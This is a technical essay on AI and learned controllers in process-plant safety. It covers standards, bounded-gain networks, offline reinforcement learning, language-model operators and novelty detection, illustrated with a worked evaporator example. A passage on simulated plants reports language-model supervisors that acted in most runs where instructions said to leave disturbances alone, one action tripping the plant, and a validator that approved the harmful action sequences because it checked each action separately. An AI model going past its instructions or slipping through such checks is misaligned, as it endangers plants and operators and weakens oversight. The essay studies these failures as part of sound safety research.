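Certification also needs a specification. An engineer can specify the tank's safety function in one sentence: when the level reaches 3.7 metres, close the inlet valve within 30 seconds. A technician can test this by raising the level and timing the valve. TR 5469 explains that, for a learned model, the choice of training data takes the place of a written specification. The two years of tank records don't include the right response to an inflow of 16, so a tester has no correct answer to compare with the model's output.

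Even a large set of tests gives limited assurance. The parts of an ordinary program usually correspond to parts of the problem, so a tester can check them one at a time, but most fitted models lack that structure. Adding training data on cold feed may also change how the model handles warm feed, so engineers have to repeat tests that the old version passed.

Engineers once raised similar objections to programmable controllers. Lundteigen recounts that safety logic ran on electromechanical relays until the 1980s, and that many specialists distrusted software because its faults could stay hidden and people could change it too easily. The industry then developed methods for writing safety software, and the first edition of IEC 61508 set them out in 1998. Manufacturers now sell certified programmable safety controllers. Fitted models may eventually gain acceptance in the same way, but conventional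 safety programs have the advantage that engineers write them from a specification and can limit them to code that is easy to check. ABB, for example, bars loops from safety programs written in one of its controller languages. A neural network is harder to simplify in this way because its behaviour depends jointly on thousands of fitted numbers.

### What standards and regulators say about AI

IEC 61508 already has an entry on AI, in a table of techniques for designing safety software. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, says the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. This is weaker than a ban, and its scope is uncertain because TR 5469 gives the entry's title as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which seems to cover software that corrects faults and not every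 use of a fitted model. Lundteigen is stricter, writing that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. TR 5469 says the entry is under review for future editions.

TR 5469 itself is more open to AI, though as a technical report it offers information and sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology by how well engineers can verify it:

- Existing safety standards are enough for some models, such as a simple linear function whose parameters an engineer has worked out by hand.
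- Other models need additional methods of testing and design.
- For the rest, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out.

Deep-learning models are more likely to need additional methods, or to have no adequate ones, than to fit the existing standards.

According to the report, engineers can use the existing standards for any kind of AI model that is outside the safety functions, provided that separation and limits on its behaviour prevent it from affecting those functions. The report puts AI that changes how often a safety system has to act in a more demanding category. The tank's learned controller probably belongs in that category, since a badly chosen level can cause extra trips. Its engineers would have to find suitable ways to verify it or restrict its setpoints until it could not make the safety system act more often. But a learned component with very tight limits does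 little more than follow them.

ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies that published the report, are developing it into a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Its scope includes conventional safety functions that protect against failures of an AI system. The comment period on the committee draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. In July, Lundteigen said the conversion of TR 5469 into a formal standard was still in progress.

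The nuclear regulators come closest to endorsing the functional-safety view. They advise using the simplest suitable technology and several independent layers of defence, and suggest that conventional systems could limit an AI component's inputs and outputs. If every output within the limits is safe, engineers can rely more on the surrounding system and less on the AI. The regulators still suggest that using AI to handle radioactive material in a sealed glove box could be worthwhile, because the reduction in workers' radiation dose may far outweigh the risk of damage to the box. Their paper carries a disclaimer that it is neither a requirement nor guidance. Like TR 5469, it records expert opinion and contains no failure statistics for AI in working plants.

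### Hazards that nobody foresaw

Fixed protection covers only hazards that someone foresaw. Process engineers commonly look for them by carrying out a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A group of specialists goes through the plant section by section, combining quantities such as flow, pressure and level with guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse". For the tank, "more level" prompts them to consider overflow, and "less level" prompts them to consider dry evaporator tubes. They list the causes, consequences and existing protection for each deviation, then decide whether to add more protection.

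The group can miss a hazard. Suppose a cleaning chemical left in the feed line reacts with the tank's solution and gives off a toxic gas. If nobody foresaw this, the tank has no gas detector, and its safety instrumented system does nothing while the level stays at a normal 2 metres. The learned controller has no relevant data either. An operator who smells the gas may be the only protection, which is a good reason to keep people involved.

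Defenders of fixed protection reply that engineers do not have to foresee every cause. The tank's safety function acts at 3.7 metres whether the level rose because of a record inflow, a stuck sensor, a bad setpoint or an operator's mistake. The nuclear regulators similarly describe reactor protection as a system that acts when process measurements pass defined limits. This reply is strong where the danger appears as a level, pressure or temperature that a separate sensor can measure. The function also works without detecting whether the condition is new to the plant.

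The cause still matters if it makes the level rise faster than the valve can close. The tank has room for 0.6 cubic metres between 3.7 metres and the rim. With an inflow of 16 cubic metres an hour and the outlet shut, that space fills in two and a quarter minutes, and the valve needs only 30 seconds to close. If an upstream failure sent in 120 cubic metres an hour, the space would fill in 18 seconds and the tank would overflow before the valve had closed. Engineers have to assume a fastest credible rise when they choose a trip point, and an unforeseen event may be faster.

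Fixed protection also leaves most everyday decisions open, such as which setpoint to use for cold January feed or how to avoid wasting steam while the level is within limits. But it changes when consulting an operator is worthwhile. Suppose a separate function shuts off the steam before the evaporator's tubes burn out. It works 199 times in 200, and each shutdown costs $20,000 in lost production. The average loss from a harmful action then falls from $1,000,000 to about $25,000. If consulting the operator still costs $2,000, the chance of harm that justifies it rises from 0.2% to 8%, even with an operator who never fails. A plant with good automatic protection can therefore let its learned controller act in more unfamiliar conditions, provided the owner accepts some extra shutdowns and shutting down is itself safe.

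## The case for extending what the controller can handle

Some engineers would rather extend what the controller can handle so that it doesn't need to ask an operator. Fixed protection doesn't cover everyday setpoints, and the burden of frequent requests can outweigh their benefit. If the tank controller's model gave a sound answer for the cold January feed, the chance of harm would fall below the hand-over threshold and nobody would have to review the decision.

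Handing over a decision also works only if someone competent is available. Start-ups and product changes have long depended on a few expert operators, and *HOFLON* warns that many of them are retiring with knowledge that is hard to write down. A plant that falls back to a fixed setpoint also loses the controller's savings, such as those Google has reported from letting AI control data-centre cooling directly. The difficulty in extending what the controller can handle is getting its model to behave sensibly where it has no data.

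### The dispute over neural networks

By about 2000, software suppliers were selling neural networks for model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model to predict the results of possible moves and picks the best. The controller relies heavily on the model's gain, which is how much an output changes per unit change in an input. If opening a valve by one more point raises a temperature by 0.5 °C, the gain is 0.5. To raise the temperature by 2 °C, the controller divides 2 by 0.5 and opens the valve by 4 points.

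Turner and Guiver, in *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network*, a paper for the 2003 European Control Conference, gave ten reasons never to use neural networks in a controller that directly affects a plant. They worked for AspenTech, which was selling an alternative. Their objections were:

1. Networks contain regions where the gain is zero. A controller that divides by the gain then calculates an infinite move.
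2. The gain can have the wrong sign, so that the controller closes a valve it should open. Training methods that look for this check only a small sample of the possible inputs.
3. Networks cannot extrapolate, although a predictive controller has to consider combinations that are rare in the plant's records.
4. Training matches a network's outputs to the data, not its gains. Its slope tends to reflect where data were plentiful, and not how the process behaves.
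5. Engineers cannot reliably work backwards from a wanted output to the input that would produce it. With several valves, the predicted gains may be so alike that the calculated moves become huge, even if every gain is within its limits.
6. Every network in industrial use needs suppressing, for example by blending it with another model or capping its gains.
7. Nobody would accept a valve that stuck at random and sometimes moved the wrong way, so nobody should accept software that does the same.
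8. Networks need a great deal of data, which may require expensive plant tests.
9. They need retraining whenever the process changes, which means waiting months for data or paying for more tests.
10. A technology that needs so many safeguards is the wrong one for the job.

The objections about gain are the strongest, because they follow from the controller's arithmetic. The claim that networks cannot extrapolate is too broad, since their behaviour outside the training data depends on their design. Turner and Guiver offer no survey showing that every industrial network needs suppressing. Safeguards don't prove that a component is unsuitable, because the tank's PID loop also has an interlock behind it. Retraining doesn't have to take months either, since engineers at one cooling plant retrained their model every day.

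### How a gain reverses or vanishes

Suppose engineers fit a small network to the evaporator's records to predict the strength of the product from the steam flow. Let x be the steam flow relative to its usual value, in units chosen so that the records run from −1 to 1. The fitted formula is:

strength = tanh(x) − ½ tanh(x − 3) + a constant

The second tanh term is almost flat between −1 and 1, so the data hardly constrain it. Changing its minus sign to a plus and adjusting the constant would alter predictions within the range of the data by less than 0.04, but the sign determines which way the controller moves the steam valve outside that range.

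| Steam flow x | Network's gain | Steam change calculated to raise strength by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +0.10 |
| 1 (edge of the data) | 0.38 | +0.26 |
| 2 | −0.14 | −0.72 |
| 3 | −0.49 | −0.20 |
| 6 | −0.005 | −20 |

If more steam in fact always strengthens the product, a controller using this network at x = 3 cuts the steam when it should add some. The product gets weaker, so the controller cuts the steam again. At x = 6 the network predicts that steam has almost no effect, and the controller calculates a steam change ten times as large as the whole recorded range.

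### Bounding the gain

AspenTech's answer was to design the network's slope first. The tanh function never leaves the range from −1 to 1, so a gain made of tanh terms has known limits. Turner and Guiver built a network of this kind for the gain and integrated it to get the model itself. Their simplest example, applied to the evaporator, is:

strength = log(cosh(x)) + 1.1x

gain = tanh(x) + 1.1

The gain lies between 0.1 and 2.1 for every x, and the curve approaches a straight line far from the data. In a larger network, the gain is a constant plus a weighted sum of tanh terms, so it cannot differ from the constant by more than the sum of the weights' absolute values. Engineers can calculate these limits from the weights and enforce them during fitting, so that the limits hold for every input, including untested ones.

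With such a bound, the controller never moves the steam the wrong way because of a reversed model gain, and never divides by almost zero. The prediction can still be inaccurate, because a gain between 0.1 and 2.1 means that three units beyond the data, the strength could have risen by anything from 0.3 to 6.3.

The engineers may also have chosen the wrong bound. More steam normally boils off more water, but if the heating surface gets too hot, a film of vapour insulates it and boiling slows. The real gain then reverses, while a controller using the bounded model keeps adding steam.

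Bounding each gain separately also doesn't resolve the fifth objection. Suppose two valves each affect two outputs, and engineers allow all four gains to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. All four gains could then equal 1, so the valves would have identical effects and no combination of moves could raise one output without raising the other. Turner and Guiver claim that their network is guaranteed to be invertible, but with several valves this is true only if the bounds are tight enough to rule out such cases.

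They report more than 30 applications in polymer production and quote a satisfied customer at a polyethylene plant in Gelsenkirchen. But the product changes they plot for that plant are simulated, and they do not compare their network with an ordinary one under conditions held out of the data.

Pavilion Technologies, a rival supplier, kept ordinary networks and constrained them. Process Engineering's *Easy as APC* (2004), an article by a Pavilion manager, describes synthetic data points that engineers can place where records are sparse. These points have no target output and only control how the model behaves there. The software can also continue the model in a straight line from the edge of the data, and hard limits outside the network restrict its gain as a failsafe. Turner and Guiver complained about this kind of suppression, but the limits still work if the training constraints miss a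 region.

### Training on physics

Another of Pavilion's methods uses equations to generate the missing data. *Designing Neural Network Gain Models That Extrapolate for NMPC* (Martin, 2002) describes correcting a physics-based model with a neural network. Engineers run this mixed model beyond the plant's normal range and train a second network on the results. For the tank, they could start from the heat needed to warm and boil the liquid, fit a correction for heat losses, and generate examples for inflows up to 20 cubic metres an hour. An inflow of 16 would then fall within the range of the second network's training data.

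Martin says the procedure guarantees extrapolation to whatever degree the application requires. It guarantees that the second network has examples to learn from, but those examples are only as good as the mixed model. The heat balance holds at an inflow of 16 as well as at 12, but the correction may not, because engineers fitted it to records that stop at 12. The method therefore suits processes whose physics engineers know well and whose corrections are small.

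### Why learning from logs overvalues untried actions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller entirely on past records, with no trial and error on the plant. The algorithm estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward that will follow it, with an update of this form:

value of an action = immediate reward + γ × value of the best next action

Here γ is a discount slightly below 1, say 0.9. The algorithm estimates the value of every possible next action and uses the highest estimate. Suppose every level setpoint between 1.8 and 2.2 metres has a true value of 100, and the algorithm estimates these accurately. Nobody has ever tried 3.2 metres, which is above the alarm, but the model extrapolates a value of 130 for it. The algorithm uses the 130 and so adds 27 too much (0.9 × 30) to the value of the preceding action. If the model had extrapolated 70, the algorithm would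 have ignored it. Errors therefore push the values upwards, and the controller learns to prefer actions whose value is exaggerated. A controller learning by trial would fill the tank to 3.2 metres and discover the mistake, but a controller learning only from logs has no way to discover it.

An established remedy, implicit Q-learning, learns only from the values of recorded actions and favours the better ones. In 2025, researchers at Imperial College London and Shell published two methods intended to improve on it.

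HOFLON searches for better actions but penalises unfamiliar ones. Its value model learns from the rewards that actually followed each recorded action, which avoids the faulty update. A second model, an autoencoder, squeezes each combination of plant state and action into four numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar combinations accurately and strange ones badly, so the rebuilding error serves as a map of the region that past operation covered. At each step, an optimiser picks the action with the highest score:

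score = predicted total reward − λ₁ × rebuilding error − λ₂ × (change from the last action)²

The two λ's are weights that an engineer sets. The researchers tested *HOFLON* on a simulated polymerisation reactor starting up and a simulated paper machine changing from a light grade to a heavy one. For each plant, they trained it on 100 runs under randomly tuned PI controllers and evaluated it on 100 new runs. On the reactor, its average error in polymer concentration was 0.187, against 0.222 for the PI controllers and 0.242 for implicit Q-learning. On the paper machine, it controlled ash and moisture better than both, but paper weight worse (0.165, against 0.119 for the PI controllers). The paper gives reward totals, but the totals are identical for the two plants, so at least one set is almost certainly a copying error.

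These results do not show that HOFLON can handle unfamiliar conditions, because the test runs had the same operating range, starting conditions and noise as the training runs. It also beat randomly tuned PI controllers, not the expert operators whose knowledge it is meant to preserve. The penalty can make the controller less likely to choose a level of 3.2 metres, but it cannot stop the upstream unit from sending 16 cubic metres an hour. At that flow, every action the controller could take is part of an unfamiliar combination.

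The other method corrects a finished controller's actions as it runs. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how far each action would leave concentration and temperature from their targets. They restricted the network so that, in any given state, the predicted distance is a convex function of the action. Its graph is therefore bowl-shaped, with no false low points. At each step, the system shifts the controller's proposed action a little way downhill, towards the smallest predicted distance.

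They tested this on a similar simulated reactor, during a start-up and two product changes. A score of 0 matches the worst PI run in the training data, and 100 matches the best.

| Controller | Mean score alone | Mean score with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the logged actions | 39.5 | 71.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 92.0 | 92.3 |

The correction greatly improved a weak controller but did little for a strong one. In start-ups it slightly lowered the strong controller's average score, from 98.6 to 96.7, but raised its worst score from 72.7 to 81.1. An ordinary network predicted costs much more accurately than the convex one, explaining 99% of the variation compared with 73%, but its corrections controlled the reactor less well. So a reliable slope can matter more to a controller than an accurate prediction, as Turner and Guiver had argued. But convexity, like a gain bound, constrains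 only the shape of the model. In unfamiliar conditions the model's minimum may be in the wrong place, and Durkin and colleagues tested no conditions outside the three scenarios in the training data.

### General-purpose models that choose a fallback

A general-purpose AI model has learned from text and images far beyond one machine's records, so it may recognise a burning roof as a bad landing site even if no drone in the company's logs has encountered one. Robotics researchers have used such models to decide what a machine should do when its normal controller faces a situation it can't handle.

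*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called AESOP, in which a fast detector compares each scene a drone encounters with a store of past ones. If the detector finds nothing similar, a slower language model decides whether the scene is harmless and, if not, which of several prepared fallbacks to use, such as landing in a field. While the model decides, the flight controller keeps the drone on a path from which it can still reach each of the fallbacks under consideration.

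In written scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4 judged correctly 90% of the time whether an anomaly called for a fallback. It caught 89% of the dangerous anomalies and raised false alarms on 10% of the harmless ones. In 500 simulated drone scenarios, AESOP always reached the fallback that the language model had chosen. A planner that did not account for the language model's delay succeeded 23% of the time, and one that began planning only after the danger appeared succeeded 15% of the time. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but GPT-4 took about 19 seconds on average when it reasoned step by step in the hardware tests. Many plants could tolerate that delay. Even when the tank is filling at 3 metres an hour, its level rises only 1.6 centimetres in 19 seconds.

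*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that plans a route to a fallback instead of choosing from a fixed list. AI models do the slow work in advance, identifying possible places to go, such as empty flat roofs, and listing the kinds of danger to expect. When an alarm sounds, a fast check compares nearby objects with those dangers in about a hundredth of a second, and a planner finds a safe route in 1.3 seconds. The check can treat a ladder as safe but a person on a ladder as a hazard.

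With the best text-comparison model for each task, the check averaged 97% accuracy on dangerous and safe scenes for boats, and 90% each for road vehicles and a walking robot in a room under construction. No model was best at all three tasks, and one that scored 90% on road vehicles scored only 66% on the robot. Engineers still have to describe the general fallback strategies.

Neither group tested its system on an industrial plant. A plant version of AESOP might choose among a fixed setpoint, a reduced feed and a shutdown, but it could not help if none of those was safe.

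### Language models as plant operators

Researchers have gone further in simulation and let language models manage the recovery itself. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for faults that a plant's written logic does not cover. The model proposes an action, and a separate validator checks it against rules or a simulation before the plant carries it out.

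*OperAItor* measures how much the validator matters. It simulates a reactor followed by a distillation column in 20 scenarios with faults such as pump failures, leaks and loss of cooling. Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop, at an assumed cost of $399,000. With three of the four language models tested, validated agents cut the stops to between five and eight and recovered $209,000 to $265,000. The smallest model had 13 stops without validation and seven with fixed rule checks, but 15 when a second call to the same model checked its proposals. In four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, no single permitted action could have prevented a stop, so five stops is close to the fewest possible with single actions.

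The comparison with no agent favors the agent, since a real plant would have an operator. Alhazmi used tougher comparisons on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. One was full conventional control, with loops that engineers had designed for upsets, and the other was a script of nine alarm-response rules. Each supervisor faced 13 scenarios three times, with different measurement noise each time. In 15 of the 39 runs, the correct response was to do nothing.

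| Supervisor | Runs kept going, of 39 | Needless interventions, of 15 | Mean production, m³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loops only | 24 | 0 | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 39 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Nine-rule script | 39 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 1,058 |

The language models were far better than the basic loops, but no better at avoiding trips than a short list of rules, and they produced less than conventional control. They were better at diagnosis, and Sonnet 5 at high effort ended with the right cause in 67% of runs, compared with 8% for the script. Correct diagnosis could matter when nobody has written a rule for a fault, though these scenarios did not require it.

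The language models' main weakness was intervening unnecessarily. They acted in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no action, despite instructions to leave self-correcting disturbances alone, and one of those interventions tripped the plant. In all three trips under language models, the validator had approved every action the plant carried out. It simulated each action separately for six hours, but the trips came from sequences of actions that slowly filled or drained a vessel.

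Alhazmi's simulator also had access to the plant's exact state and the current disturbance, which is not possible in a real plant. In a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the system ran without handing over to an operator for 100% of operating time with this simulator, and 84.5% with one that had no information about the disturbance. Adding a cautious rule against needless intervention lowered the share to about 40%. The rule was the obvious fix for the models' tendency to intervene too often, but it brought back most of the hand-overs that the models were supposed to remove.

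All these plants were simulated. The physical tests that Alhazmi lists from earlier work are much smaller, such as a temperature loop in a laboratory.

### What would count as success

The most convincing evidence for extending a controller would come from comparing it with a trained operator in conditions that engineers had kept out of its training. For the tank, engineers could remove every record with an inflow above 11 cubic metres an hour, train the controller on the rest, and compare its predictions with what happened at inflows between 11 and 12. They could then test the controller and several operators at an inflow of 16 on a training simulator that the controller had never used. The results should include needless interventions, lost production and hand-overs as well as trips, because a supervisor can avoid every trip by running the plant too cautiously.

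Such a test can only cover conditions that someone thought to include. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that a system's safety guarantees do not carry over outside the domain engineers specified for it. If the tank's owner specified inflows up to 16, good results at 16 would justify fewer hand-overs within that range but would not support letting the controller act at an inflow of 25.

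None of the plant studies has met this standard. The tests of HOFLON and the convex correction used the same kinds of conditions as in training, and neither OperAItor nor Alhazmi included human operators. Alhazmi's language models had no special training on the test plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, so his scenarios are closer to a held-out test. But researchers have published on that process since 1993, and the models may well have learned from their work. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) measures models against a human qualification, but answering exam questions is different from bringing a plant through an upset.

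The samples are also small. By the 3/n rule, 39 independent runs without a trip would put the chance of a trip below about 7.7% with 95% confidence, but these runs were 13 scenarios repeated three times, which is weaker evidence. With the tank's cost ratio of 0.2%, an owner who assumed a 7.7% chance of a trip would leave the decision to the controller only if operators failed more than about 7.5% of the time.

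## Can a controller recognise unfamiliar conditions?

A plant can hand over an unfamiliar decision only if it has a way to detect that the decision is unfamiliar. A novelty detector calculates a score from the plant's readings and flags them when the score crosses a threshold. The simplest detectors compare each reading with its past range. More powerful ones compare combinations of readings, or check whether the plant responds to an action as a model predicts. No single calculation reliably detects all four sources of novelty in the tank example: a new operating region, a new combination of familiar values, a faulty sensor and a changed plant.

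### Range checks

A range check stores the lowest and highest recorded value of each reading and flags anything outside them. The tank's recorded inflows run from 8 to 12 cubic metres an hour, so the check immediately flags an inflow of 16. It needs very little computation, and the flag shows the operator which reading is unusual and by how much.

The weakness of a range check is that it tests each reading separately. On a graph of inflow against feed temperature, the two recorded ranges mark out a rectangle. Because high inflows came in summer, the tank's data fill only a diagonal band, leaving two corners empty. The January feed, 12 cubic metres an hour at 20 °C, falls in one of them but passes both checks. In *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, a patent first filed in 1991, Kramer, Leonard and Ungar say that, for this reason, range checks frequently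 overestimate the region where a network's output is valid.

More readings make the problem worse. If each of ten readings can be in the upper or lower half of its range, there are 1,024 combinations, and a plant whose readings rise and fall together may have operated in only a few dozen of them.

### Hotelling's T²

Hotelling's T² measures how far a set of readings lies from the average, allowing for how the readings normally move together. The first step is to standardise each reading by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the tank's inflow averages 10 cubic metres an hour with a standard deviation of 1, and its feed temperature averages 28 °C with a standard deviation of 4. An inflow of 11.5 then becomes 1.5, and a temperature of 22 °C becomes −1.5.

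For two standardised readings, z₁ and z₂, with correlation r, the formula is:

T² = (z₁² − 2r × z₁ × z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

If the correlation is 0.9, the denominator is 0.19. When both readings are 1.5, the numerator is 2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25, or 0.45. When one is 1.5 and the other −1.5, the middle term changes sign and the numerator is 8.55.

| Feed | Standardised readings | T² |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 m³/h at 34 °C | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.4 |
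| 11.5 m³/h at 22 °C | 1.5 and −1.5 | 45 |
| 12 m³/h at 20 °C (January) | 2 and −2 | 80 |

If the readings follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 99% of ordinary pairs score below about 9.2. The warm feed scores well below this limit and both cold feeds score far above it, although each reading on its own is within its recorded range.

For any number of readings, the formula is:

T² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

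Here x is the list of current readings, m is the list of their averages, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and how each pair varies together. The square root of T² is called the Mahalanobis distance.

### Squared prediction error

A plant with hundreds of readings can't easily use T² in this form. Many of its readings are nearly copies of one another, so some combinations hardly vary at all, and T² divides by those tiny variations. Measurement noise can then produce enormous scores. Engineers usually first apply principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation. They calculate T² on those patterns alone:

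T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … (one term for each pattern kept)

Here t is the strength of a pattern in the current readings and λ is that pattern's usual variance. The squared prediction error, or SPE, measures everything left over. The detector rebuilds each reading from the kept patterns and adds up the squared differences:

SPE = (z₁ − rebuilt z₁)² + (z₂ − rebuilt z₂)² + …

The main pattern in the tank's inflow and temperature is that they rise together. Rebuilding the readings from this pattern replaces each one with the average of the two. Readings of 1.5 and −1.5 average zero, so both rebuilt values are zero and the SPE is 1.5² + 1.5², or 4.5.

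| Feed | T² on the main pattern | SPE |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 m³/h at 34 °C | 2.4 | 0 |
| 11.5 m³/h at 22 °C | 0 | 4.5 |
| 13.5 m³/h at 42 °C | 12.9 | 0 |
| 99% limit | 6.6 | 0.66 |

When the detector keeps only the main pattern, T² gives the cold feed a score of zero, the same as an average feed. SPE flags it because its inflow and temperature don't follow their usual relation. The feed at 13.5 cubic metres an hour and 42 °C follows that relation but lies further along it than any recorded feed, so only T² flags it. Plants therefore normally use both measures.

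SPE can also detect the stuck level sensor if the detector's inputs include both flows and the level's rate of change. In the records, the level rises whenever inflow exceeds outflow. A level reading that stays constant while 2 cubic metres an hour accumulate breaks that pattern, even though each reading is ordinary on its own.

Neural networks can do the same for curved patterns. Pomerleau trained a network to steer a vehicle from a small camera image, with far fewer internal units in the network than pixels in the image. These units learned to represent features that were common in training, so they could not accurately encode an unusual road, such as one with a different number of lanes. The network also rebuilt the image from these units, and the quality of the rebuilt image indicated how far to trust the steering. HOFLON uses the same kind of error, the difference between the original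 and the rebuilt version, to penalise unfamiliar actions.

### Measuring how much data lies nearby

T² works best when the data form a single oval cloud. Suppose the tank took 8 cubic metres an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays, and never anything in between. The average would be about 11, so T² would rate an inflow of about 11 as the most familiar, even though the plant had never run at that rate. Drawing the smallest boundary without dents around all the data would not help, because it would also enclose the gap between 8 and 12.

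A density method estimates how much training data lies near the current readings. One way is to put a small bell-shaped bump on each recorded point and add up the heights of the bumps at the current readings. At 11 cubic metres an hour, the total would be almost zero. Low density is a reason to distrust a fitted model, because training reduces the error on recorded points, and the model's predictions in a region without any can be badly wrong without increasing that error.

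In 1994 Bishop applied this idea to an industrial problem in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. He was concerned that engineers could not show a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and he identified novel inputs as an important source of error. He scored the novelty of each input by its density and related the score to the reliability of the network's output. He tested the method on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) describes the task of measuring a mixture of oil, water and gas without putting instruments into the flow. The test shows that the idea was practical for a monitoring instrument, but a controller also changes the conditions it will meet next.

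Kramer, Leonard and Ungar built the density calculation into the network itself, in a design they also published as a paper in 1992. Their network consists of units that each respond to one small region of the input space. A unit's activation is 1 at the centre of its region and falls towards 0 with distance. The network produces its usual prediction and two further kinds of output:

- The density of training data near the current input, which shows whether the network is extrapolating.
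- An error band around each prediction, based on how badly the network predicted nearby training points when engineers left them out of training.

The density is a weighted average over the units:

density = (sum of activation × local density) / (sum of activations + 1 − largest activation)

Far from every unit, all the activations approach zero, so the top of the fraction approaches zero, the bottom approaches 1, and the density falls to zero. The error band, however, stops widening far from the data and settles at the value for the nearest unit. For the tank, an inflow of 16 would get much the same error band as an inflow of 12, and only the density would show that no data supported the prediction.

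Kramer and colleagues tested the network on a simulated reactor in which a hotter feed yields more product up to a reactor temperature of 434 K and less above it. A controller using the network beyond that point would correct in the wrong direction, the gain reversal that Turner and Guiver later warned about. The network learned from 114 examples with feed temperatures between 370 and 430 K. In the test, the feed ran normally for 15 minutes and then warmed by 1.5 K a minute. They report that the predictions became inaccurate after 22 minutes, and that the density fell below the lowest value in the training data at the same time. A simpler warning, based only on the largest activation, came at 30 minutes, after the feed had warmed by another 12 K.

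This is a good result for density, but it comes from a single slow change in a simulator. The boundary also depends on the number of units. In another of their tests, 15 units gave only a coarse outline of the training data and 30 gave a better one.

The method soon reached the market. In *Neural Networks for Fault Diagnosis Based on Model Errors or Data Reconciliation*, slides for an instrumentation conference, Stanley (1993) described a package sold by his employer, Gensym, that could recognise novel cases. He told users that networks made of local units could warn about extrapolation while running, but that the standard kind could not. A separate detector can now supply this warning for any kind of model. Hodge and colleagues call a separate detector a wrapper and one that is part of the model a filter. A filter needs only one algorithm, but its performance depends on the model's.

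### A distance measure for nuclear instruments

A recent wrapper comes from North Carolina State University and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre. Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Model Agnostic Reliability Quantification of Machine Learning Models in Instrumentation & Control Systems*, score each prediction by its distance from the nearest training point. For a single input, their formula amounts to:

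reliability = 0.2^(distance / radius)

The score is 1 at a training point and 0.2 at one radius away. Engineers choose a radius for each input, in that input's physical units, based on how far from a training point they are willing to rely on its data. If the tank's engineers chose 0.5 cubic metres an hour, an inflow of 12.2 would score 0.53, and an inflow of 16 would score about 0.000003. With a cut-off of 0.5, the plant would accept the prediction at 12.2 and reject it at 12.3.

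Chen and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated reactor cooled by two sodium pumps. One pump slowed down, and a neural network estimated the temperature at the centre of the fuel, which is difficult to measure directly. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 10 °C. The network was trained on cases in which the pump kept at least 51.6% of its speed. In the unfamiliar cases, the pump slowed to 38.7% or less, and sometimes stopped. The researchers deliberately used a poor network so that there would be plenty of errors to detect.

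| | Familiar range | Unfamiliar range |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions rejected | 4,084 of 4,719 (87%) | 3,487 of 3,887 (90%) |
| Correct predictions rejected | 931 of 14,756 (6%) | 3,783 of 10,648 (36%) |
| Accepted predictions that were wrong | 4.4% | 5.5% |

The measure protected users about equally well in both ranges. But in the unfamiliar range it did so by rejecting half of all predictions, and 52% of those it rejected were correct. If each rejection had meant calling an operator, about half the calls would have been unnecessary.

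The measure compared three quantities with the training data, including the predicted fuel temperature. It could therefore catch a wrong prediction at familiar inputs, because the records showed a different temperature there. Plants will not always have this advantage. Chen and colleagues had tested the measure with only three quantities and planned to try it with more, noting that training sets can contain more than ten.

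### Checking whether the plant responds as predicted

A detector can also compare what the plant does with what a model says it should do. The difference is called a residual. The simplest model for the tank is that liquid does not appear or vanish:

residual = inflow − outflow − floor area × rate of rise in level

When 12 cubic metres an hour flow in, 10 flow out and the level sensor works, the level rises 1 metre an hour and the residual is 12 − 10 − 2 × 1 = 0. If the sensor sticks, the measured rise is zero and the residual becomes 2. If the flow meters are accurate to a few per cent, the detector can flag the mismatch within minutes, long before the safety instrumented system trips the plant.

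An equation of this kind also holds outside the experience base, and a fault nobody planned for still produces a residual. Stanley counts both as major advantages over a network trained on raw readings. The pattern of residuals also helps with diagnosis. If a pipe has several flow meters, one that reads high upsets the balances on both sides of it in opposite directions, whereas a leak upsets only one balance.

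The same property prevents the balance from detecting a new operating region. If 16 cubic metres an hour come in and 10 go out, the level rises 3 metres an hour and the residual is still zero. A range check catches this case easily.

Where there is no simple equation, engineers can fit a model that predicts the next readings from the current ones and the controller's action. Suppose the model predicts that the evaporator will use 2.2 tonnes of steam an hour, but it actually uses 2.5. The inflow, level and temperature are familiar, but the residual of 0.3 tonnes an hour shows that something has changed, perhaps scale on the tubes. A stuck valve shows up in a similar way, when the plant's log records a command to open but the flow doesn't change.

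Residuals can be calculated only after the plant responds, which is too late for some purposes. A distance or density check can reject a proposed setpoint of 3.2 metres before the controller applies it.

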